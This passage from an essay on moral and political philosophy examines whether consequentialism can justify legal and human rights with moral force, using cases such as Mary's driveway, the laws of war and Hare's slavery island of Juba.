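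Tanyi and Miklos argue that everyone can know that rights exist to promote well-being without each person being free to revise them. Most institutions have public rules about how to change their other rules. A constitution, for instance, can require a large majority for an amendment. Tanyi and Miklos admit that this solution is "not watertight", but think that well-designed institutions can change slowly enough for people to trust them.

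Germany's constitution goes further and prohibits amendments that would affect the principle of human dignity on which the judges relied in the hijacked plane case. A right that a large majority can remove gives the least security to a minority that most people hate, so some rights may be more useful if nobody can change them, even though a consequentialist might worry that a harmful rule could then not be corrected.

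Goodin accepts the name "government house utilitarianism" for his own view, but not because of the secrecy the name suggests. He considers the objection that officials could follow general rules in public and break them in secret whenever this did more good. They might hide any one violation, but a practice of secret violations would be much harder to hide. If the public discovered the practice, people would lose confidence in all the rules, so even the first secret violation carries a large risk.

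This is a good reason not to give officials secret powers, but Goodin concedes that it does not rule out every secret violation. Public rules can prevent an elite from changing everyone's rights without their knowledge. Even so, a utilitarian would have to approve of breaking a rule in secret if the benefit were large enough and the risk of discovery small enough.

### One set of principles or two?

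Rawls's later theory holds that principles of justice apply to the basic institutions of society but not directly to what individuals do within them. Liam Murphy (1998), in *Institutions and the Demands of Justice*, calls this kind of view dualism and rejects it. He thinks the same fundamental principles apply to institutions and individuals. As Tanyi and Miklos put his objection, it would be perverse to require people to establish institutions that pursue a goal without requiring them to pursue the goal themselves.

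Berkey (2016), in *Against Rawlsian Institutionalism about Justice*, similarly argues that Rawls's view misunderstands what our concern about justice is fundamentally about. In an interview for the Blog of the APA's *Early Career Research Spotlight* (2019), he gives the example of someone who could donate a large sum to a political campaign that would make institutions much less unjust if it succeeded, but is virtually certain to fail. Giving the money to an organisation that reliably improves the lives of unjustly disadvantaged people would seem to do more for justice.

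The argument applies to taxes too. Some philosophers hold that nobody should have more than a certain amount of wealth and that the state should tax away the rest. *Limitarianism, Institutionalism, and Justice* (2016) replies that if their reasons for the tax are good, rich people should use their surplus wealth for the same goals even before the law requires it. Likewise, if hunger is a good enough reason to create a legal right to food, it is also a reason for someone who can afford it to feed a hungry person where no such right exists.

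The dissertation *Institutions and Social Justice* defends Rawls against this criticism, arguing that Murphy and G. A. Cohen, another critic, misunderstand how principles for institutions and for individuals work in a view like his. But a consequentialist does not need to defend Rawls. Tanyi and Miklos agree with Murphy that a single criterion of rightness applies to everyone, and disagree only with the claim that everyone must therefore aim at the best outcome. A legislator and a private citizen have different decision rules because they have different powers and information.

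This reply is convincing where institutions work reasonably well, but less so elsewhere. Tanyi and Miklos accept that people in a failed state may have no general duty to fight for better institutions, because they would probably achieve too little. Berkey's example suggests these people could still have a duty to help one another directly. Since Tanyi and Miklos judge acts by their consequences, they should agree, and they do allow that people may sometimes have to promote the good directly. But then the people with the fewest institutions to help them may have the most demanding duties.

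The boundary between persons and institutions is also not entirely sharp. Goodin (1998), in *Public Service Utilitarianism as a Role Responsibility*, argues that citizens and voters, as well as officials, have a responsibility to judge public policy by utilitarian standards. A woman who votes on whether to allow torture warrants helps choose a public rule, so she should consider how it would affect every suspect and how every future government could use it. If she later finds a burglar in her house, she is making a private decision about how to treat one person.

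If a single standard applies to both persons and institutions, a consequentialist has no basic reason to limit human rights to claims against institutions. On Pogge's account, the Canadian father who killed his daughter did not violate her human rights. But her interest in staying alive justifies both the state's duty to protect her and her father's duty not to kill her. A consequentialist could reserve the term "human rights violation" for what states do, but would need a practical reason to do so.

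## When the justified rule and the best act conflict

A legislator comparing rules considers their effects over many years, but someone who has to follow the chosen rule may see that breaking it once would do more good. The philosopher David Lyons argued in "Utility and Rights" (1982) that a utilitarian then cannot explain why the rule should stop that person. Lyons took utilitarian accounts of rights seriously, and his 1994 collection, *Rights, welfare, and Mill's moral theory*, includes essays on how Mill's analysis of moral concepts might account for the force of rights. But the last essay concludes that utilitarianism cannot explain the moral force even of legal rights that it might justify creating.

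### Mary's driveway

Mintoff, in *Can utilitarianism justify legal rights with moral force?*, sets out Lyons's argument through his main example. Mary rents a house with a garage, and she alone may use the driveway that leads to it. Late one night a neighbour parks there without asking, to save himself a long cold walk from the nearest legal space. He expects to move his car in the morning before she needs to get out, and he does.

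Lyons assumes that the law giving Mary a legal right to her driveway is morally justified, unlike the laws that gave slaveholders rights over slaves. He asks whether her right also has moral force, meaning that it gives other people a moral reason to respect it even when breaching it would do slightly more good. Lyons describes this force as a threshold. Wanting to avoid a cold walk would be a good enough reason to park on land that nobody had a right to, but not on Mary's driveway. The threshold has a limit, since the driver of an emergency vehicle may block the driveway even if Mary refuses. Her right also protects her own choices, so she may keep the driveway empty on a night when lending it would do a little more good.

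The argument has five steps.

1. Utilitarians judge everything by how well it promotes welfare, so an institution or an act is justified only if no alternative would promote welfare better.
2. Even the best institutions sometimes permit or require acts that do not promote welfare best.
3. A utilitarian who can justify Mary's legal right therefore cannot always justify the acts that respect it.
4. A legal right has moral force only if people should sometimes respect it when a breach would do slightly more good.
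5. A utilitarian can therefore justify Mary's legal right, but not its moral force.

Invented figures can illustrate the second step. Suppose avoiding the walk is worth £10 to the neighbour. There is a 1 in 20 chance that Mary will need the driveway that night, and being blocked in would cost her £100, so her expected cost is £5. Parking there once does £5 more good than harm. If the law let anyone park there, drivers might do so on 300 nights a year and gain £3,000 between them. But Mary could no longer rely on her garage and would have to rent another for £4,000. The law that gives her exclusive use is therefore better by £1,000 a year, even though breaking it on one night does good.

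Mintoff gives two reasons why such conflicts are inevitable. Lawmakers cannot feasibly consider every circumstance, so a rule will sometimes do harm in cases they overlooked. And a law meant to deter people has to penalise certain acts whether or not they do harm. Suppose wardens fine everyone who parks on Mary's driveway without permission £60, which is enough to stop someone who would gain only £10. If the wardens let drivers off whenever Mary had not needed to get out, the average fine would fall to £3, and people would park there most nights. The legislature therefore has to tell wardens to fine some drivers who did more good than harm.

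Lyons's argument is harder for a utilitarian to escape than the one about the surgeon. There, if she cannot show that the young man has a moral right, she can still say, like Bentham, that the only real rights are legal ones, and that utility justifies those. But Lyons's argument is about those legal rights. If they have no moral force, she recommends a law and then has to tell the neighbour that, apart from the fine, he has no reason to obey it when he can do slightly more good by breaking it.

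### Judging the neighbour by a moral code

The American philosopher Richard Brandt answered Lyons in *Utilitarianism and Moral Rights* (1984), where he argued that the supposed logical difficulty is unreal. In *Comments on Professor Card's Critique* (1984), a reply to a critic of that paper, he explained that he judges acts by the moral code that rational people would support for a society they expected to live in. An act is right if that code permits it. Brandt did not consider himself a committed utilitarian, but he was inclined to think that this code would maximise utility.

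Such a code would probably tell people to respect legal rights that do good on the whole, except in emergencies. It would not exempt drivers who think their parking will be harmless, because too many drivers would use the exemption. The neighbour therefore acts wrongly and the ambulance driver does not, so Mary's right has the limited moral force that Lyons described.

Brandt avoids the argument by rejecting its first step, the claim that utilitarians judge each act directly by its effects on welfare. He can still count as a utilitarian by Lyons's own definition, which requires that welfare be the only *fundamental* basis for moral appraisal. Welfare can still be fundamental if it determines the moral code. Like Hooker, though, Brandt has to answer the charge of rule-worship.

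Brandt's view also helps with Mary's side of the example, because he thinks people can have a moral right to do something wrong. For instance, he has a right to speak publicly about politics, but he may misuse it. Likewise, it may be mean of Mary to refuse the neighbour, but he still has to accept her refusal.

*A New Instrumental Theory of Rights* (Sherman 2010) justifies enforcing rights differently. Sherman grounds duties in people's interests, and thinks that a duty takes away our liberty to act on competing reasons. On this view, Mary's interest in her driveway does not have to outweigh the neighbour's interest in avoiding the walk, because his interest no longer counts as a reason for him to park there. Sherman adds that we must ask whether a flourishing society needs to secure an interest before we ask whether coercion would do more good than harm. Otherwise we would count the neighbour's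 lost freedom to park as a cost of enforcement, when he was never morally free to park there. This would explain the moral force of rights, but Sherman does not accept Mill's utilitarian account of right action, and an act-consequentialist has to count the neighbour's cold walk like any other effect.

### Training the warden

Brandt thought that Lyons's argument does succeed against R. M. Hare, whose two-level theory still judges each act by its consequences. In his comment on Lyons's essay, published in the same volume, Hare had relied on the dispositions that officials should have. If wardens asked in each case whether a fine would do any good, their town would soon have no effective parking law. A utilitarian who trains wardens, police officers and judges should therefore teach them to care about people's legal rights and to uphold those rights without calculating the consequences. Officials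 trained this way will treat Mary's right as having moral force.

This explains why officials should *think* that Mary's right has moral force. But if a warden knows that letting one driver off would do slightly more good and that nobody would find out, Hare's own standard implies that he should let the driver off.

Richards (1988), in *Prescriptivism, Constructivism, and Rights*, examines Hare's further defence that utilitarian critical thinking justifies the constraints rights theorists want, and that cases where the two conflict are unrealistic. Richards finds neither argument convincing. He thinks the limits on adding up gains to different people belong to critical thinking itself, so critics who insist on them are not just repeating everyday intuitions.

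The claim that conflicts are unrealistic is much more plausible for the surgeon than for Mary's neighbour. Surgeons rarely meet a real exception to the rule against killing patients, and they cannot reliably recognise one. Empty driveways at midnight are common, and a neighbour who knows when Mary leaves for work can easily tell that his car will not be in her way. But much less is at stake in the neighbour's case. Many people would accept that he did nothing seriously wrong, whereas hardly anyone would say the same of an official who tortured a prisoner for a slight gain. Hare's reply therefore works best for the rights that matter most, though not if the official really does know that torture would be best.

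Hare also needs to explain when officials may reconsider the rules. If they may do so in any calm moment, Mary has little protection against a warden who thinks clearly. If their training makes them unable to reconsider, they may keep enforcing a rule long after it has stopped doing good. Institutions can reduce this problem by having different people apply and review the rules. The warden applies the parking law and the council reviews it every few years, whereas a private person has to do both.

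### Officials who expect one another to calculate

Officials also have to rely on one another. As *Institutional Consequentialism and Global Governance* points out, if every official aimed at the best outcome, each would expect the others to abandon a shared plan as soon as something better came up. If police officers skip the warrant whenever they think a search would do more good without one, a judge can no longer assume they had one and has to investigate every search herself. The officers may then withhold facts that would worry her. Dividing the work between police and judges reduces what each has to know only if each can trust the other to follow the rules.

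Miklós and Tanyi allow that some officials, perhaps especially senior ones, may sometimes apply the consequentialist principle directly. This seems sensible, because a minister who divides a budget between hospitals and roads can hardly avoid comparing their benefits, whereas a prison guard has no need to weigh the benefits of beating a prisoner.

They add that two-level theorists usually treat everyday rules as summaries, which people may break when the rules no longer produce the best results. Lyons's argument applies directly to such rules, since a summary gives the guard no reason to refrain once he knows his case is different. A legal penalty would change what is in the guard's interest, but Lyons was looking for a moral reason to respect the prisoner's right.

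Miklós and Tanyi leave open another view, on which the right act is the one the best institutions require. That view would give legal rights moral force in much the same way as Brandt's code, but to adopt it they would have to give up their act-consequentialist criterion of rightness.

It also matters whether the official is considering enforcing a right or violating one. Flathman (1984), in *Moderating Rights*, notes that the official in Lyons's discussion is deciding whether to enforce a right against somebody else. Police officers have some discretion about this, and an officer who decides not to act does not always exceed his powers. An official who wants to violate the right himself is in a different position, and human rights are mostly supposed to protect people from officials like him. A consequentialist can easily explain why the law should leave a guard no discretion to torture,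 but she still needs to explain why it would be wrong for him to exceed his legal powers when doing so would be best.

### Keeping to a plan

Mintoff compares the problem with one about individual rationality. On what he calls the economic theory of rationality, a choice's rationality depends only on how well it promotes the agent's own welfare. A person may then have good reason to adopt a rule or disposition but no reason to act on it when the time comes.

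Suppose Ann's crops ripen a week after Ben's. Ann will help Ben with his harvest if she can tell that he intends to help with hers. The person who gets help gains 10 units of welfare and the helper loses 4, so both will be 6 units better off if they help each other. Ben therefore has good reason to form the intention. But once his own harvest is in, he will lose 4 units by helping Ann and gain nothing further, so according to the economic theory he should stay at home. If Ann can predict this, she will not help him in the first place.

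Some philosophers reply that if Ben had good reason to form the intention, having formed it gives him a reason to carry it out. Mintoff thinks this reply solves much of the problem about rationality, and that a similar reply may partly answer Lyons. Considerations of welfare would justify a society in adopting a rule that gives Mary exclusive use of her driveway. Once adopted, the rule's existence would justify people in respecting her right.

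This account has some advantages. It explains how the existence of Mary's legal right can make a moral difference, which is what Lyons meant by moral force. It may also explain why this force is limited, since a sensible person keeps to her plans despite small temptations but gives them up in an emergency.

The main difficulty is that Ben made his own plan, but the neighbour may never have agreed to the parking law. He may have voted against it or arrived in town last week. We would need a further argument to show that a society's plan gives reasons to each member.

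A utilitarian also has to explain why the plan should matter to someone who can see that departing from it would do more good. If she says people who abandon their plans usually do worse, she returns to Hare's argument about dispositions. If she says plans matter in their own right, welfare is no longer the only thing that determines which acts are right. She could say welfare is still fundamental, because it determines which plans a society should adopt. But this is close to Brandt's position, and she would no longer be an act-utilitarian.

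### Judging everything by its consequences

The replies so far either judge acts by a justified rule or explain why people should usually follow such a rule. Greaves (2016), in *Global consequentialism and the morality and laws of war*, explores a theory that judges acts, rules, laws, motives and ways of deciding, each directly by its own consequences. She presents it as a middle ground between a theory that treats rights as basic facts with no further explanation, in which Jan Narveson saw only "darkness and confusion", and simple act-consequentialism, which leaves no room for rights.

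Global consequentialists need to know both what they are evaluating and what people will do with it, which Greaves calls its role. The best laws to enact may differ from the best laws to campaign for, since a campaign might fail or provoke a backlash. The best act to perform may differ from the best act to *try* to perform. On Greaves's formula, something is the right thing of its kind for a given role if giving it that role has better consequences than giving the role to any alternative, or to nothing at all. This formula gives several verdicts in the case of Mary's driveway.

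| What we evaluate | Its role | The best option |
|---|---|---|
| An act | The neighbour performs it tonight | Parking on the driveway |
| A way of deciding | The neighbour uses it whenever he comes home late | Asking Mary first |
| A law | The legislature enacts it | Exclusive use for Mary, with fines for others |
| A standard of blame | Local people apply it to drivers | Blaming anyone who parks there without asking, except in an emergency |

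A rule-consequentialist would use one of the lower rows to correct the first row and conclude that parking is wrong. Greaves points out that this requires a further principle, that an act is right if it conforms to the selected rules, and that this principle is not about consequences. A global consequentialist accepts every row as it stands.

Someone who accepts the whole table may not believe that Mary, or anyone else, has moral rights. An act-consequentialist can already say that it is often useful to *tell* people that they have rights, whether or not they do. Greaves therefore considers a "thick" version of the theory, on which people really do have a moral right to life if the moral system that would be best for some purpose, such as regulating our behaviour, recognises one. Unless we specify that purpose, there may be no definite answer to whether the right exists. Greaves acknowledges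 that people who treat rights as basic will reject this, because they think there could be a right to life even in a world where recognising one would do no good.

Global consequentialism also limits which outcomes can count as good. If moral rules determine which rights people have, a global consequentialist cannot count rights violations as bad outcomes when deciding which rules are best. Greaves therefore thinks that the theory needs an account of the good that does not presuppose moral rules, such as one about how well off people are.

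On the thick version, Mary can have a genuine right that the neighbour ask her first, because the best moral system for regulating behaviour includes it. But the first row of the table has not changed, so parking there tonight is still the right act. Global consequentialism can give us true statements about rights, but not the threshold Lyons was looking for, at least when we judge a single act.

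### A law that permits wrongful killing

Greaves tests the theory on a dispute about war. International law gives soldiers on both sides the same permissions and prohibitions, even if one side is the aggressor. They may kill enemy soldiers, but they may not deliberately attack civilians or kill prisoners. The philosopher Michael Walzer thinks these laws match the morality of war. On his view, people lose their right not to be killed when they pose a serious enough threat to others. Soldiers on both sides pose such a threat, but civilians and prisoners generally do not.

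Many philosophers now reject this principle. Someone who fights back against a violent mugger threatens him, but does not lose her right not to be killed by him. Someone who hires a hitman does lose that right, even if he never touches a weapon. McMahan, in *Laws of War*, applies the first point to a young Polish man who enlists to resist the Nazi invasion. He puts on a uniform partly to uphold the convention that soldiers attack only other soldiers, and so draws fire away from civilians. He has not consented to being killed by the Nazis or done anything to lose his right not to be killed, so a German soldier who shoots him wrongs him, even though the law allows the killing.

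McMahan still thinks the law should allow it, at least for now. Most soldiers believe their own cause is just, and even those with doubts tend to say it is. If the law gave more permissions to soldiers with a just cause, both sides would use them. Greaves adds that victorious states would be tempted to declare their own cause just and then punish defeated soldiers in revenge. Soldiers who expected this would also have less reason to surrender. A law that treats both sides alike may therefore lead to fewer wrongful deaths than one that tries to punish only the wrongdoers.

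For similar reasons, the law should sometimes forbid what morality allows. A civilian who bears great responsibility for an unjust war may have lost her right not to be killed, and killing her might do more for a just cause than attacking soldiers. McMahan thinks a legal exception for such cases would be disastrous, because soldiers fighting for an unjust cause would claim it most often and those fighting for a just cause would overuse it.

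McMahan is not a consequentialist, so he has to explain how he can support a law that permits something like murder to prevent bad consequences. He answers that permitting murders by law is very different from committing one to prevent others, because the lawmakers only create conditions in which people will violate fewer rights. He admits that more needs to be said. His position suggests that people who believe in strict constraints on individuals can still use consequences to choose between laws, so they may agree with a consequentialist about much of what the law should contain.

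### Should morality and the best law agree?

The philosopher Henry Shue thinks the gap McMahan sees between morality and the best law makes no sense. According to Greaves, Shue holds that wherever people need laws, they always ought to obey the morally best ones. On this view, the same basic concerns, such as concern for people's well-being and opposition to cruelty, lead to a ban on nearly all killing in ordinary life and to rules about whom one may kill in war. *Limiting the Killing in War*, by Dill and Shue, proposes rules based on military necessity. These rules deliberately depart from a morality of individual rights, but Dill and Shue think them morally preferable to the alternatives.

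McMahan objects to the idea of a separate morality for war. If the outbreak of war changed the basic moral principles, we would need to know exactly when a war had begun to know whether a killing was murder. The law may work this way, but he finds it hard to believe that morality does.

Greaves thinks each is partly right. Shue is mistaken to call the gap incoherent, because a law and a personal code have different roles. A law has to be easy to enforce, whereas a conscientious soldier can follow principles that no court could apply. But McMahan exaggerates the gap. He warns soldiers not to put their own judgement above the law in conditions that make clear thinking difficult, and Greaves takes this to suggest that the best moral code for soldiers would be close to the law. She also thinks global consequentialism explains how one set of basic concerns can lead to different rules in peace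 and in war, which Shue leaves vague. The concerns determine which outcomes are good, and the best rules depend on what people know and can do in each situation.

A gap between morality and law is not in itself a defect. Most legal systems let people be unkind to their friends, because a law against unkindness would do more harm than good. The German soldier's case is more serious but has the same structure. The law permits the killing, but the Polish soldier still has his moral right, so we can say that he has been wronged and that better circumstances would call for a better law.

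The opposite gap, where the law rightly forbids what would be the right act on this occasion, is much more troubling for consequentialists. A prisoner may have a well-justified legal right not to be tortured, while act consequentialism implies that a guard should torture her if he knows that torture would do slightly more good. McMahan accepts that morality may occasionally require what the law forbids. He thinks people should then do what morality requires, admit openly that they have broken the law, and ask for leniency. But his example is an attack on civilians who, through their part in an unjust war, have lost their right not to be killed, whereas the prisoner may have done nothing to lose her right not to be tortured.

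In *Global consequentialism*, Greaves (2020) defends the theory against the charge of inconsistency, which she considers the most common objection to it. The verdicts in the table do not strictly contradict one another, since they are about different things. But a neighbour who knows that parking would be harmless must still either park or not park tonight, and according to the table, parking is right but he should decide in a way that rules it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of what to do when law and morality conflict from the question of what each should contain, and suggests that philosophers of war have not paid enough attention to the first question.

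In her chapter on war, Greaves sets the general problem aside, but suggests that we could ask which approach to resolving conflicts would have the best consequences. A global consequentialist would probably favour an approach on which people follow justified laws unless a great deal is at stake. That is good advice for the guard and the neighbour, and it allows for the ambulance driver's case. The conflict remains, though, because a global consequentialist evaluates the act as well as the approach, and the best act on a particular night may still be to depart from the approach.

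Institutions can make such conflicts rarer by giving people better information. McMahan proposes an impartial international court that would rule on whether a war is just, preferably before or during the war. If soldiers could rely on its rulings, the law might eventually treat the two sides differently without inviting the same abuses, and it would come closer to protecting the Polish soldier's right. Mary's neighbour needs something much simpler, such as her telephone number. If he can easily ask her, he no longer has to guess whether parking in her driveway would do more good, and she can let him use it on nights when she does not need it.

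## Whether the derived rights belong to every human being

Mary has a right to her driveway because she rents the house. Human rights are supposed to require no such qualification, and Card (1984), in *Utility and the Basis of Moral Rights*, doubted that a utilitarian could explain why. In this reply to Brandt, she did not dispute his answer to Lyons, but she thought that accommodating moral rights within utilitarianism did not yet show that everyone has rights against everybody just by being human. She argued that a utilitarian could grant at most that we have rights because respecting them is useful.

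Brandt, who judges acts by the moral code that rational people would support, welcomed her objections in *Comments on Professor Card's Critique*. On his view, we can separate what qualifies a person for a right from what justifies giving it to the people who qualify. In Sumner's example, being over eighteen qualifies someone to vote, but only because a rule gives adults the vote. If the best code forbids anyone to enslave a human being, then being human is enough to qualify a person for that protection.

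This shows that a utilitarian can support a universal *policy* of granting rights. A universal *moral right* requires more, because each person is supposed to have it whether or not including her does any good. Suppose a city gives free school lunches to every child because checking parents' incomes would cost more than it saved. A banker's son has as good a claim to lunch as any other child, but only because excluding him is too much trouble. If checking incomes became cheap enough, the city would have no reason to keep feeding him. A consequentialist needs to show that nobody has human rights merely because excluding them would be too much trouble.

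Brandt also has trouble deriving rights that hold against everybody, because he ties the moral code to the agent's own society. People who expect to live in a rich country might support rules that protect its residents carefully and foreigners hardly at all. Hooker avoids this problem by asking which code would be best for people everywhere.

### People whom the rules could leave out

Suppose 1,000 of a country's 10 million people belong to a sect that everyone else finds repugnant. If the sect were banned, its members would lose 50 units of well-being each, or 50,000 in total. If each of the other 9,999,000 people gained a hundredth of a unit, they would gain almost 100,000 units in total, so a utilitarian would have to support the ban. If the sect had 10,000 members, they would lose 500,000 units, and the utilitarian would oppose the ban. On this reasoning, the smaller a minority is, the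 less protection it gets.

A utilitarian can reply that the ban does good only because people hate the sect, and that a code that taught children tolerance would remove this benefit. The reply works best for a minority defined by ancestry, since teaching can change whether children hate the minority but not whether they belong to it. A code could also end the conflict over a religious sect by teaching children not to join.

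She can also point out that a government that can ban one sect may ban others, and few people can be sure that their own will always be safe. This argument has the opposite weakness. It works for religions, opinions and illnesses, because anyone might come to need the protection, but members of an ethnic majority know that they will never belong to the minority. The laws that enslaved people of African descent in the American South were public and fairly predictable, and most white people had no reason to fear being enslaved themselves.

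Together, the two replies cover many real cases, but they make the minority's protection depend on what the majority can learn to feel or has reason to fear. Neither reply would help if hatred of a group were hard to unlearn and the group were easy to single out.

In his exchange with J. L. Mackie in Frey's volume, Hare discussed whether equal concern for everyone is enough. He imagined that Tom has an overwhelming desire to sleep with Ann, who has only a slight preference for refusing him. The law should protect her refusal, although this frustrates the stronger desire. Requiring the law to be the same for everyone does not help, since a rule that women must submit to men would be just as universal in form. Hare thought we should choose the rule whose general acceptance would best serve everyone's interests, with equal weight for equal interests, and he thought this rule would give Ann a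 right to refuse.

Mackie wanted to assign basic rights to everyone from the start, beginning with a rather vague right to "a fair go". He argued that this gives everyone some protection. He also thought it easier to apply, because we can roughly tell whether a local arrangement respects the basic rights of the people involved, but nobody can tell whether it comes close to maximising the satisfaction of all present and future preferences. Hare could not see how this differed from his own theory, since both begin with equal concern and might end with the same list of rights. The sect shows one difference. Hare gives each member's preferences the same weight as anyone else's, but they may still be outweighed. Mackie can say that a ban denies the members a fair go whether or not it satisfies more preferences overall.

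People whose protection is costly face a similar problem. Hart noted in his essay on utility and rights that utilitarian arguments for equal shares assume everyone gets the same satisfaction from the same wealth. But a woman who needs £200,000 of nursing care a year gets much less well-being from each pound than most people do. Suppose the care is worth 20 units of well-being to her, and a park for the same money would give 5,000 people 0.01 units each, or 50 in total. A utilitarian would build the park. She might reply that people feel safer if they know others will look after them, since anyone can have a serious accident. This argument is weaker if she was born with her condition, because other adults already know they were not born with it.

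### The island where slavery pays

Hare's imaginary island of Juba is a society in which a different rule would have better consequences. *Slaves and Citizens* describes a benevolent elite that runs Juba's plantations for the good of all, and people from the free but poor neighbouring island, Camaica, who regularly try to become slaves there.

We can illustrate the utilitarian comparison with invented figures for 1,000 people on each island.

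| | Planters | Everyone else | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Juba with slavery** | 100 people at 90 units | 900 slaves at 50 units | 54,000 |
| **Camaica** | None | 1,000 free people at 30 units | 30,000 |
| **Juba after abolition** | 100 people at 70 units | 900 free workers at 58 units | 59,200 |

Juba does better than Camaica, but this does not show that Juba should keep slavery. The Jubans have to choose between Juba with slavery and Juba without it, and in the table they would be better off without it. A contributor to *Slavery and Utilitarianism*, an online discussion started by natcphd (2013), explains why this is likely. If a job is worth doing, employers can pay people to do it, so abolition would mostly end work that causes more misery than it is worth. The example is a problem for utilitarians only if we add that Juba would become as poor as Camaica without slavery.

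Hare did not expect anyone to find such an island. He thought that masters would be tempted to treat their slaves badly, and that owning people would gradually corrupt the masters' moral outlook and so cancel out any advantages of the system. Mill, whom natcphd quotes, gives another reason for doubt in his 1862 review of a book on the American South. He thought slaveholders valued slavery less for what it produced than because it gave them all the prestige and political power. People who want slavery for that reason are unlikely to run it for the good of the slaves.

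Hare did not think slavery was wrong simply because it violated human rights. natcphd finds three arguments against slavery in Hare's paper: it causes misery, it gives unequal weight to the equal interests of slaves and free people, and, less charitably, it is wrong because Hare says so. The first two do not apply to Juba as described, where the slaves live fairly well and the elite takes their interests into account. Hare accepted that utilitarianism is "exposed to the facts", and that a utilitarian has to study history to show that slavery produces the misery that makes it wrong.

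He regarded this as a reason to look at the evidence, and the evidence against real slavery is overwhelming. It gives utilitarians an excellent case for a universal policy against slavery, including a refusal to hear arguments that a particular island is an exception. But this policy protects a slave on Juba only because we are so unlikely to be right in thinking an island like hers is an exception. Hare's archangel, who makes no mistakes, would have no reason to free her. Most people who believe in human rights think that she has a right to be free even if freedom would leave her poorer.

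### Changing what counts as good

Some consequentialists blame these results on the use of total well-being, and give extra weight to benefits for the worst off. If each unit of well-being for the woman who needs nursing counts three times, her care is worth 60 and the park only 50. But a park that served 10,000 people would be worth 100, so small gains to enough other people would still outweigh her care.

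In *Rights, Goals and Fairness*, Scanlon (1978) describes a stronger version in which we must serve the most urgent interests first, however many people would benefit from something less urgent. This protects the woman against a park of any size. Scanlon says that this version depends on how we rank interests by urgency. If even a slight improvement in her condition outranked everyone else's enjoyment, the city could never build a park.

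Giving extra weight to the worst off does not support abolishing slavery on Juba. If abolition would make Juba as poor as Camaica, the worst-off people would have 50 units under slavery and only 30 without it. Someone who values equality for its own sake could prefer abolition because it would make everyone equally poor, but equal poverty is a strange reason for holding that nobody may own another person.

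Scanlon has a better answer, because he changes the list of things that are good for people to include control over their own lives and protection from control by others. He also denies that the strength of people's existing preferences determines how important these things are. If the majority in a country passionately wants everyone to follow its religion, and the minority is lukewarm about religion, the minority's right to religious freedom is no weaker. Nor would he let the majority's feelings determine the result in the sect example.

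According to Scanlon, a claim that people have a particular right usually rests on three further claims, which we can apply to Juba.

1. Without the right, people would behave in certain ways. Planters would decide where slaves live, what work they do and whether they may leave.
2. The result would be unacceptable, when we consider how important the various benefits and burdens are, and also fairness and equality. Nobody's life should be so completely under another person's control.
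3. Assigning the right would lead to a different result. If the law forbids anyone to own another person, workers can leave a planter who treats them badly.

If being under a master's control is as bad as losing 25 units of well-being, the life of a slave on Juba is worth 25 units and a Camaican's is worth 30. The slaves' right then holds even if islands like Juba exist, but only if control is given enough weight. If life on Camaica were harsh enough, slavery would again be the better outcome.

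Scanlon's account also explains how some rights can be universal while others vary between societies. He expects people in a wide range of societies to care about an acceptable distribution of control, but thinks the particular rights they need depend on who has power over them and how the powerful tend to behave. A society without police does not need a right to see a lawyer after arrest. Everyone may still have a right not to be at the mercy of whoever is powerful in their society.

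This right also does not always depend on other people's compliance, whereas rights do on Woodard's account. Scanlon thinks that the case against letting some people dictate how others worship in private does not depend on an existing practice of toleration. We can say the same about slavery, since a master who frees his slaves gives them control over their lives even if no other master does.

### Is Scanlon's theory still consequentialist?

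Scanlon calls his view of rights "in a broad sense consequentialist" because it justifies rights by the states of affairs they promote. Consequentialists can count control as good for people. Scanlon departs further from the usual theories by valuing fairness and equality even when they make nobody better off. He also holds that rights limit what people may do to bring about good results, so he is not an act-consequentialist. But Scanlon's view can still count as consequentialist if rightness may depend on outcomes indirectly, as it does for Hooker.

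A greater difficulty is that we may be unable to say which distributions of control are acceptable without already assuming that people have rights. We can explain the slaves' right by the harm that slavery does them if it is bad for them to have so little say in their lives. But if slavery is unacceptable because nobody is *entitled* to so much control over someone else, the right comes first and explains why the outcome is bad. Scanlon mostly argues in the first way. He says he emphasises what rights may bring people, not their value as signs of respect, and he doubts that a society of conscientious act-consequentialists without rights would be missing anything by failing to recognise people as right-holders.

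He is less confident about the right to life. He thinks it would not be irrational to join an insurance scheme that guaranteed you an organ if you needed one, in return for agreeing to be killed for your organs if your name came up. But many people would refuse, so nobody may assume that we have all agreed to it. He admits that our reluctance comes uncomfortably close to a bias of the lucky against the unlucky, and that it does not adequately justify a distinction between killing and letting die. His theory therefore supports the slave's right more firmly than a healthy patient's right not to be killed for his organs.

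Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's capability approach also changes the account of what is good, by focusing on what people are able to do and be, such as being well nourished, moving about freely or taking part in politics. Another contributor to the discussion of Hare asks whether utilitarians would accept slavery if drugs or surgery could make the slaves happy. Someone who values capabilities can reject such slavery, because a slave who feels happy still cannot leave.

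Whether this account makes rights universal depends on how we use it. A consequentialist who tries to bring as many people as possible up to a minimum level of each capability would neglect the woman who needs nursing if the same money could bring two other people up to the minimum. Nussbaum holds that a just society must bring *each* person up to it. *Dignity and Rights* (Zylberman 2025) counts Nussbaum among the philosophers who think that a person's dignity consists in the value of her basic capabilities. If the woman's dignity gives her a claim that does not depend on how many others the money would help, the theory protects her, but it is no longer consequentialist.

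### Considering one person's interests at a time

Joseph Raz showed in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that a theory can base rights on people's interests without adding the interests up. On his account, a person has a right if some aspect of her well-being is a sufficient reason to hold others to be under a duty.

In *On the Foundations of Human Rights*, Tasioulas develops this into an argument for universal rights. We can illustrate the argument with the right not to be a slave.

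1. In a given historical context, having a certain thing serves a basic interest of every human being. Freedom from slavery serves everyone's interest in making their own choices.
2. In the case of each human being, this interest is important enough to justify imposing duties on others. The planters have a duty not to own people.
3. People can feasibly carry out these duties, given human nature and social life in that context. The planters can free their slaves.
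4. Therefore, all human beings in that context have the right.

On this argument, the slave on Juba has a right to freedom even if she would be worse off free. Tasioulas stresses that a right has to serve one aspect of a person's well-being but need not make her life better overall. If the slave would starve on Camaica, her interest in food may also justify a further duty to feed her, but her hunger does not give anyone a reason to own her.

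Some philosophers object that if rights are based on interests, they must give way to larger interests, which would require us to torture one innocent person to prevent the torture of three. Tasioulas replies that this confuses a right with the interest behind it. The content of the right is a duty, and a person's interest in not being tortured may justify a duty not to torture her, rather than a duty to minimise torture. He adds that a theory can base morality on human interests without maximising them. Raz goes further and rejects the idea of maximising everyone's interests as incoherent.

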